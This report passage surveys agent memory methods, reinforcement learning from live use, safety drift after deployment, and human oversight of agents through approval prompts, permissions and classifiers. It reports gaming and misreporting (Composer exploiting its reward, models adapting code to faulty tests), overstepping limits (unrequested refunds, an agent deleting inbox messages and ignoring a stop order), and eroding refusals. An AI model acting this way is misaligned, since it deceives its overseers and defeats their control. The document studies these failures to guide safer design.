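Much of the current work on agent memory goes back to Reflexion, a method that Shinn and colleagues published in 2023. After a failed attempt, the agent writes down what went wrong and reads this note before trying again. For the Vienna trip, it might write that it searched the wrong week because it read 3/11 as 11 March. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) describes this as verbal reinforcement, since the agent learns through text instead of changes to its weights. The paper also criticises Reflexion and similar methods for building this text for single interactions, so that knowledge doesn't accumulate over the long term.

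Newer methods save the agent's lessons for later tasks. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores each lesson as an entry with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. When a new task arrives, the software finds the entries from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions. After the task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing a correct answer. The agent then writes new entries about what worked if it succeeded, or what to avoid if it failed, and the software saves them.

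Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a forum. Each agent started with an empty memory and attempted the tasks one after another.

| Model | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank | Average steps, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 and 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 and 7.4 |
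| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 and 7.3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, adding memory raised the success rate from 34.2 to 38.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0 to 57.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are useful gains, but agents with memory still failed at about half of the tasks, and stronger models have since replaced both models.

Lessons from failures improved the results. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 46.5 percent of the time with lessons from successes alone and 49.7 percent with lessons from both successes and failures. With an older method that stores successful routines, the success rate fell from 44.4 to 42.2 percent when the researchers added failures. A record of a failure seems to help only if the agent also works out why it failed.

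The judge was right only 72.7 percent of the time on these tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality by flipping correct verdicts at random, and found that anything between 70 and 90 percent accuracy gave similar results. This finding may not hold for real judges, whose mistakes are unlikely to be random. If a judge counts every booking page that shows "confirmed" as a success, it will be wrong each time the booking is still pending, and the agent will store the same bad lesson repeatedly.

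### Playbooks and skills

An agent can also maintain one long set of instructions and improve it after each task. If a model rewrites the whole text each time, the text can lose most of its content. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a single rewrite cut the text from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had achieved with no accumulated instructions.

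Their method, ACE, makes small additions and corrections instead. It uses the same language model in three roles. A generator attempts the task, a reflector identifies what helped or went wrong, and a curator turns these findings into short entries. Ordinary software then merges the entries into the existing list. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. The travel agent's list might include an entry on checking whether a fare is refundable, marked helpful 40 times and harmful twice.

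Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 57.2 percent by learning from practice tasks, using only the results of running its code. Showing it the correct answers as well raised the score only to 59.4 percent. When ACE learned during the test, with no practice beforehand, the score was 56.1 percent.

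But ACE depends on good feedback. When it learned without the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 percent on labelling terms in financial documents, where no program reports an error. Accuracy on financial calculations still rose from 67.5 to 78.5 percent. An agent booking travel gets a clear response from the airline's system when a flight has sold out, but no signal that the traveller would have preferred the hotel beside the office.

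*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also changes the procedures an agent uses to write its instructions. The paper reports training 13.6 times faster than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs. But an inspector would then have to follow changes in both the instructions and the method that produces them.

### How a reward changes a choice

Notes and playbooks change what the model reads. Reinforcement learning, in contrast, adjusts the system according to a number, the reward signal. One of its simplest rules keeps an estimate, Q, of the average reward that an option brings:

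Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the system has just received and α, the learning rate, sets how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose Q is 0.50 for a certain kind of fare, α is 0.1 and the latest booking earns a reward of 1. The new estimate is 0.50 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.50), or 0.55. If the next booking earns 0, the estimate falls to 0.55 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.55), or 0.495. Each new result reduces the influence of older ones by a tenth, so the estimate can adjust when conditions change but never settles completely.

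Training adjusts a large language model's weights so that actions with higher rewards become more likely, and the model doesn't keep a table of such estimates. Still, the rule shows how an agent can learn the wrong behavior from a reward that looks sensible.

In an invented example, a travel company gives its booking agent a reward of 1 if nobody complains within a day and 0 otherwise. The agent can buy flexible fares or cheaper non-refundable ones. Some travellers or their managers complain as soon as they see the price of a flexible fare, but hardly anyone complains about a non-refundable one. Weeks later, a fifth of the trips change. Changing a flexible ticket costs nothing extra, but a non-refundable ticket becomes worthless and its replacement costs 600 euros.

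| | Flexible fare | Non-refundable fare |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 500 euros | 430 euros |
| Complaints within a day | 10% | 2% |
| Average Q after 20 bookings, starting from 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Average Q in the long run | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Average cost including later changes | 500 euros | 550 euros |

The agent will learn to choose non-refundable fares because they earn more reward. If it buys them for all 10,000 of the company's trips in a year, the company will pay 500,000 euros more than it would have for flexible ones. The agent breaks no rule and deceives nobody. Non-refundable fares would be cheaper overall for a company that changed fewer than about 12 percent of its trips, but the agent would learn the same preference at both companies because the reward doesn't account for later changes.

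### Late results, shared credit and untried options

The company could wait 30 days before giving the reward. If every traveller who loses a ticket complains by then, the long-run estimate for non-refundable fares falls to 0.78 (0.98 × 0.80), while flexible fares stay at 0.90, and the agent's preference reverses. But at 10,000 trips a year, the agent will make about 820 more bookings before it gets the result of the first one. The company could avoid this delay by estimating the likely cost of a change at the time of booking and subtracting it from the reward, but the agent would then learn any error in the estimate.

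It is also hard to tell which step deserves the reward. The Vienna trip took ten steps, and a complaint afterwards could be about the connection in Frankfurt, the distance from the hotel to the office or an email to the client. A common training method called GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. In the basic version, every step of an attempt gets the same credit, including a useless search in a successful attempt. Credit for useless steps should tend to cancel out over enough attempts, but a company can't buy the same flight 16 times to compare the results.

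Rewarding only the final result also leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained, which lets agents find shortcuts, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes. Rewarding individual steps can fail too, and the same paper describes agents that call a required tool but make no real use of what it returns. For example, a travel-booking agent rewarded for opening the cancellation rules might open them and still buy the wrong ticket.

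An agent may also never discover a better option. Suppose an airline introduces a third fare, which costs 450 euros and allows changes for a small fee. An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate will never buy it, because the estimate for the new fare starts at 0.50 and the one for non-refundable fares is 0.98. As with the recommendation engine's untested flights, the remedy is to try the new option occasionally, but each trial now spends somebody's money and affects somebody's trip. It would be safer to start with trials in a simulator or on bookings that the company can cancel for free.

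### Reinforcement learning from live use at Cursor

Programming avoids some of these difficulties, because results come quickly and a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. Cursor first trained Tab, its code-suggestion model, on live use. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

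0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 20 percent chance earns −0.05, so the model learns not to show suggestions whose chance of acceptance is below 25 percent.

This training method needs data from the version it is currently improving. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users, collect their responses and compute the next update, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers benefited from fewer interruptions, but the higher acceptance rate alone overstates that benefit.

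Tab is a copilot with a narrow choice of actions. Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the new version before release. In a randomised comparison with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response times fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and Cursor published them without confidence intervals.

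Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, since it earned no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward gave the model no incentive to stop, and the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

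Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because real users object when an agent doesn't do its job. This is plausible for programmers, who gave feedback on most edits within an hour. It is much less convincing when an agent books non-refundable fares, because travellers are happy with them for weeks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but clearer, because users will judge a complete result.

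### Does memory teach as much as training?

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings: a software project, a file system, a simulated laboratory and a database. The tasks in each setting shared something an agent could learn, such as how the database was organised. The agent worked on each task in rounds of 16 attempts. The researchers scored only the first round, before the agent had learned anything from that task, and used any later rounds to give it more experience. They repeated the experiment with five different task orders.

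Without any learning, the model succeeded 28.8 percent of the time. The best method of keeping earlier attempts in its context raised this to 49.4 percent. Adding weight updates with GRPO raised it to 51.6 percent, and another method of updating weights had mixed effects. Most of the improvement in this test therefore came without changing the model's weights, though a larger model or a longer series of tasks might give a different result.

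Drawing on earlier attempts also made the agent less careful. It looked things up less often, which saved time, but it often skipped inspecting the current task or verifying its work. A travel-booking agent with the same habit might remember that a hotel allowed free cancellation in March and book it in November without reading the new terms. Training with GRPO restored much of this checking while keeping the time savings.

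### Drift after deployment

Several studies have found that learning from results can make agents less safe, even when nobody attacks them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a case similar to the fare example. A customer service agent's memory linked refunds with good ratings, so the agent began to offer refunds that customers had not requested.

They followed one such agent through 100 simulated conversations and gave it ten test requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable through the test after the 50th conversation, then suddenly got much worse at the 60th. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

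Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and ratings that made a harmful shortcut look successful. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60 percent of cases. Without the records, no model ever took it. The researchers designed the records to be tempting, so the 60 percent figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary experience would mislead an agent, but the comparison shows that adding the records was enough to cause the behaviour.

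In a more worrying case, a programming agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before it stored any lessons, but only 54.4 percent after three rounds of learning from ordinary programming tasks. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9 percent.

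The other kinds of learning had similar problems. After an automatic method improved a programming workflow, refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, although the new workflow looked harmless. It produced three answers and tended to choose the most detailed one, which could also be the most dangerous. Agents that wrote and reused their own tools acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of test cases on average. Models that trained themselves on data they had generated also became less safe, and further safety training only partly reversed the loss.

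Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether learning from harmless tasks makes agents more likely to comply with harmful requests. They let agents built on seven models store lessons from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. Every model complied more often with the lessons than without them. On a set of harmful web-browsing requests, compliance rose from 37 to 51 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 22 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet when the agents learned as they went. Replacing the lessons with extra instructions of the same length brought the rates back to 38 and 17 percent, so the lessons caused the increase, not the longer text. In a simulated household, compliance stayed high for all seven models as the agents kept learning.

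Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lessons from completed tasks, which describe how to get things done but contain little about when to stop. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests. A company could therefore check every entry in an agent's memory, find each one accurate and harmless, and still have an agent that has become too willing to act. However, both studies measured responses to harmful requests, which most users never make, so the results don't show how much harm such drift causes in practice.

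Feedback can mislead an agent even before the agent stores anything. Results become part of the agent's history, and it may change its work to satisfy them instead of doing the job. Pan and colleagues (2024) call this in-context reward hacking, because it happens without any change to the model's weights. *COBALT* (2026) gave models some faulty tests for their code and found that even recent models often adapted their programs to the wrong results. In the travel example, a budget checker that counts only one night of a two-night stay could lead an agent to book a far too expensive hotel.

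### A test certifies one version

When someone approves an agent, they have tested its model together with the memory, prompts and tools it had at the time. If the agent then books 190 trips a week and stores a note on each, a week later it will be using a memory that nobody has tested. Changes to airline websites already make old test results less reliable, but here the agent itself has changed, which is a problem for a buyer or regulator who approves a system only once.

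Versioning means numbering each complete state of the system and recording that number with every action. The model's name alone is not enough to identify the state. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists things that can change an agent's later behaviour, including memory entries, retrieved text, workflow rules, skills, adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model) and files shared between agents. With a complete record, an inspector could rebuild the agent that bought a particular ticket and see which notes it had read.

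Developers can check whether an agent has got worse at something it used to do well by repeating a fixed set of tests after each important change. The set should include requests the agent ought to refuse, since the programming agent in Shao and colleagues' study might have looked like an improvement if it had been tested only on ordinary tasks. If an agent has memory, developers should test a copy of it, because the original may otherwise remember the answers. Some tests also need to be new each time, or developers will gradually choose versions of the agent that happen to do well on the old ones.

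A small number of tests can miss rare mistakes. If a new version makes a certain mistake on 1 percent of trips, 100 test trips have a 63 percent chance of including it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 have a 95 percent chance. Frequent releases give more faults a chance to reach users. A new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 a year, and if 1 percent of them had a serious fault that the tests missed, users would receive 17 or 18 faulty versions a year.

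For these reasons, developers often release a new version to a few users first. If the travel company used a new version for 5 percent of its trips for a month, that version would handle about 42 trips and have a 34 percent chance of revealing the same 1-percent mistake. A staged release of a few days would also miss the cost of non-refundable fares. The release needs to last at least as long as the slowest important result takes to arrive, which is much easier for code edits than for travel.

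Monitoring has to continue after the full release. Cursor tests each version of Composer, but it noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring. For an agent that changes its own memory, the equivalent is to follow the agent through a series of changes, which *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* calls longitudinal evaluation. Shao and colleagues did this by running their ten requests after every tenth conversation. The travel company could test a copy of its agent every week and compare the share of non-refundable tickets it buys.

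### What a rollback restores

If a new version turns out worse, the company can return to an earlier one. This is simple for weights, prompts and tools if somebody kept the old files. A company that rents its model can return to old weights only if the supplier still offers them.

Memory is harder to correct, because useful and harmful lessons accumulate together. Restoring last month's copy would remove the preference for non-refundable fares, but also a traveller's new passport details and the note that a certain hotel has closed. Deleting single entries is more precise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that readable entries like those in ACE would let people remove outdated or private information selectively. But the agent may have written other notes influenced by the deleted entry, or passed the entry on to another agent. A company that records where each entry came from can look for those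 notes and copies too.

The problem may also return after the company restores the old version. If the reward stays the same, the agent will learn to prefer non-refundable fares again. The same can happen if developers train a later model on the log of bookings made by the faulty version.

A rollback changes only the agent, so the company still owns every non-refundable ticket it has bought. If it recorded the agent's version number with each booking, it can at least list the upcoming trips that version booked, ask those travellers whether their plans are firm, and set money aside for any trips that may not go ahead.

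## How people oversee systems that act

A rollback can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but somebody has to notice the mistake first, preferably before it does any harm. With a copilot this is fairly easy, because it stops after each draft and the user has only that draft to read. The agent that booked the Vienna trip took ten steps, many of which depended on earlier results, and by next month it may have new notes in its memory. Its overseer can check it at several points, but will miss something at each one.

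| What someone reviews | In the Vienna trip | A mistake this can reveal | A mistake this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output | The finished itinerary | A hotel in the wrong city | A cancelled dentist's appointment that the itinerary doesn't mention |
| A plan | "Reserve a hotel, buy the direct flight, email the client" | A step she doesn't want, such as the email | Anything the agent does once the direct flight has sold out |
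| An action | "Buy the flight via Frankfurt for 560 euros" | A wrong date or price | Harm that depends on earlier steps |
| A trajectory (all the actions and observations of one task) | The record of all ten steps | The choice to give up the hotel beside the office | A slow change over many trips |
| A changing system | Versions, memory and bookings over several months | A growing preference for non-refundable fares | One bad booking |

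### Deciding what to delegate

The cheapest time to prevent a mistake is before handing over the task. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, propose three factors for deciding how much of a decision an agent can safely take:

- preference specifiability, or how fully a person can state what she wants before she sees the options;
- outcome verifiability, or whether software can check the result against objective criteria such as price and arrival time;
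- stakes and reversibility, or how much a mistake would cost and whether anyone could reverse it.

Delegation works best when preferences are explicit, results are easy to check and little is at stake. Abdollahpouri and colleagues consider a nonstop return flight for under 500 dollars highly delegable and a honeymoon in Japan hardly delegable. Although a bad film does no harm, they also give a low rating to choosing something to watch tonight, because people can't specify in advance what they will enjoy and software can't check whether they enjoyed it.

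The three factors can favour delegating some parts of a task but not others. For the Vienna trip, the traveller can state her dates and budget in advance, and software can check both. But she can't say in advance whether she would give up the hotel beside the office to save 20 euros, because she doesn't know the choice will arise. The ticket is also non-refundable. It would make sense for her to delegate the searching and the cancellable reservations, and to make the decisions about the hotel and the ticket herself.

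Researchers at Spotify proposed this framework but didn't test whether people regret delegating the tasks it rates as unsuitable. They also suggest returning a decision to a person when the agent's confidence is low. This depends on the agent's confidence reflecting how likely it is to be right, and Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were no better at this on general research tasks. A fixed rule, such as requiring the agent to ask before any non-refundable purchase, doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

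People can oversee a delegated task more or less closely. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's decision before it acts, whereas one with a human on the loop acts while a person watches and can intervene. According to Mondaq, a McKinsey consultant told a London conference in September 2026 that most live uses would keep a person in the loop for another six to 12 months, while more repeatable work could move to supervision within two to three years.

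### Limiting what the agent can reach

Anthropic describes two broad ways to limit the damage an agent can do: supervise its behaviour, or restrict what it can access. Restrictions work even when nobody is paying attention. The traveller's employer could give the agent a card that works only for airlines and hotels and declines any charge that would take the trip's total over 900 euros. It could also let the agent add calendar entries but not delete them, which would have kept the dentist's appointment on the calendar.

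It is hard to choose limits that suit each person. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) give the example of a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel service, and it would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport details. They examined 21 proposed systems for setting permissions and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they could barely inspect or control.

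One alternative is to let people write their own rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. One group approved or refused each action. Another saw only the ten actions that an automated reviewer forwarded to them. A third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

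| | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer, then the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The rules did worst because they mostly postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually agreed. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two unrequested actions without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

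No real money or messages were involved, and some of the unrequested actions were mild, such as a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. The gap between the rules and the automated reviewer was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the basic problem seems likely to occur elsewhere, because "ask" feels like the careful choice and commits the user to nothing.

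### Approving the plan

When an agent presents its plan, a person can object before it acts. Users seem to take this opportunity seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but approve 97 percent of its requests to take a single action.

A plan is easier to judge than a technical command and takes little effort to change. But it also contains more to disagree with, so a programmer may reject a sound plan just to adjust a detail. The 39 percent figure is evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show whether they catch the bad ones.

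Some systems let users edit the plan directly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates websites. Someone buying museum tickets could change the plan so that the agent uses the museums' own sites instead of resellers. The paper also cites earlier research in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

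People may treat an approved plan as a description of what will happen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers do this with programming agents. The traveller's approved plan would have included the direct flight and the hotel beside the office, but she got neither. She would be better protected if she approved conditions as well as steps, such as a hotel within ten minutes' walk of the office and a total under 900 euros, and the software checked with her whenever the agent could not meet them all.

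### Approving single actions

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that major agent platforms have independently arrived at this kind of pause before consequential actions. Some platforms let the person do more than allow or refuse. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a developer can have the user confirm an action, or can return control to the user, who can then change the action's details or add information before it runs.

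An approval prompt is useful only if the user can tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. The paper notes that prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any instructions.

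Even a clear request for approval can hide a problem that began several steps earlier. Suppose the traveller tells her agent to send the client her arrival times and nothing else. The agent copies her whole booking confirmation, including her passport number, into a file called "itinerary" and asks permission to email it to the client. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so she sees no reason to refuse.

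Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts help with such cases. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four designs, made 12 decisions apiece about an agent's proposed actions, half of which were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
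| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to show what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the traveller's case, the linked version would show that the agent had built the attachment from her booking confirmation and was about to send it to the client. The original instruction would appear above it, and she would have to compare the two herself.

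Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from linking the facts could be chance, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 percent credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with both the log and the linked version.

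### The cost of reading everything

Good approval prompts take longer to read, and an agent can produce many of them. If an employee oversees 20 tasks a day, each with 60 actions, and spends 15 seconds on each action, she needs five hours. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers worked at roughly that pace when they saw the short description, and they approved more than half of the unsafe actions. People took 33 seconds with the linked version, and at that pace she would need 11 hours.

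She could instead spend an hour reading the 20 plans, at three minutes each, and then review only the irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, which would be about ten of her 1,200. At two minutes each, those would add 20 minutes, bringing the day's review to about 80 minutes. If every task had two irreversible actions, like the Vienna trip, she would have 40 to review, and the total would be two hours and 20 minutes.

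This works only if software can correctly identify the irreversible actions. Nobody reads the other 1,160 or so before they run, so permissions and automated checks have to cover those.

Asking less often can also make each answer more reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats oversight as a matter of spending a limited budget of human attention. It contrasts a guard that asks a person five times with one that asks so often that she is approving by habit when the malicious action arrives. The share of dangerous actions she stops is:

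share stopped = share shown to her × share she recognises

In an invented example, a selective guard shows a reviewer 80 percent of the dangerous actions and she recognises 60 percent of those, so she stops 48 percent. If another guard shows her every action, but she recognises and stops only 10 percent of the dangerous ones, more of them get through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* relies on modelling rather than on tests with people. Attackers may also exploit reviewers' limited capacity, and the Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers out with prompts.

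### Anthropic's test of people against a classifier

Anthropic published the largest test of approval prompts in August 2026 to explain a change in Claude Code. The agent had normally asked users to approve its actions. In the new default, auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) checks each tool call instead. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.

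Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

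Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the other numbers in this table follow.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

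Many Claude Code users had already stopped reading permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of its command-line users had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without a classifier, these users would often have had no check on Claude Code's actions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

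It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Outside opinion of auto mode is mixed. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompting, but he worries about the remaining 11 percent and wants more independent confirmation. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that it missed far more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported.

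People did much better in the two smaller experiments than in Anthropic's.

| Experiment | What people read | Unsafe or unrequested actions among the prompts | Share people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands in a coding session | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | A brief description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked history | Instructions, history and consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
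| Yan, approving every action | A description in plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The tasks and participants differed too much for a strict comparison, but the third column probably matters a lot. Someone who has just refused two bad requests will look more closely at the next one than someone who has seen 50 harmless commands in a row. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, so Anthropic's experiment is the most realistic of the three in this respect.

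### What automated review cannot settle

In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who approved 46 percent of them. Exactly half of the group bought one of these, travel insurance for 12 dollars. The reviewer had correctly identified the insurance as unrequested, but it could not predict which travellers would want it. A better model might predict this more accurately, but it can't detect a preference when people haven't decided what they want.

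Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a stricter classifier catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. A hospital and a hobbyist should strike different balances, so the classifier's developer can't choose one for both.

Automated review can also lack the evidence it needs. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which sources, so it could connect the traveller's passport number to the file called "itinerary". It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. If its record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of "allowed", which other reviewers could sensibly copy. But it checks actions against the user's written restrictions, so it would not treat sending the passport number as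 a violation if the traveller had never mentioned it.

When auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A run of blocks may mean that the agent is attempting something dangerous, and the decision then depends on human review, which did worse than auto mode in Anthropic's experiment. The user might be more alert after repeated blocks than the testers were after repeated harmless prompts, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

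### Watching and interrupting

As people get used to an agent, they tend to stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

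Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking everything to stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the increase in interruptions has a simpler explanation, since users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing and need to interrupt it only when they let it run. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments or how many bad actions went uninterrupted.

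People most often interrupted the agent to add missing technical information or correct it (32 percent of interruptions), or because it was slow or doing too much (17 percent), according to Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a summary of the study.

The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice of approaches, and in 13 percent of cases it stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The user gets such questions while she can still influence the work, and she doesn't have to watch for them. However, an agent asks only about the uncertainties it recognises. The travel agent had a clear budget and knew how to meet it, so it had no obvious reason to ask about the hotel. Training can also make an agent ask too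 many questions, as Cursor found when its agent used them to avoid risky edits.

People appear to oversee agents less on complex tasks than on simple ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in the same study, 87 percent of tool calls on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. One likely reason is that complex tasks involve too many steps for anyone to follow.

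Watching an agent work is also dull. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Most wanted to do something else while the agent ran, and when they returned, they found it hard to work out what had happened. On a task about the price of annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was there to correct the agent.

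### Stopping

An agent may keep acting after a person tells it to stop. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without doing so and continued after she told it to stop. A dependable stop control, like a block on payments, has to work in the surrounding software instead of relying on the model to obey.

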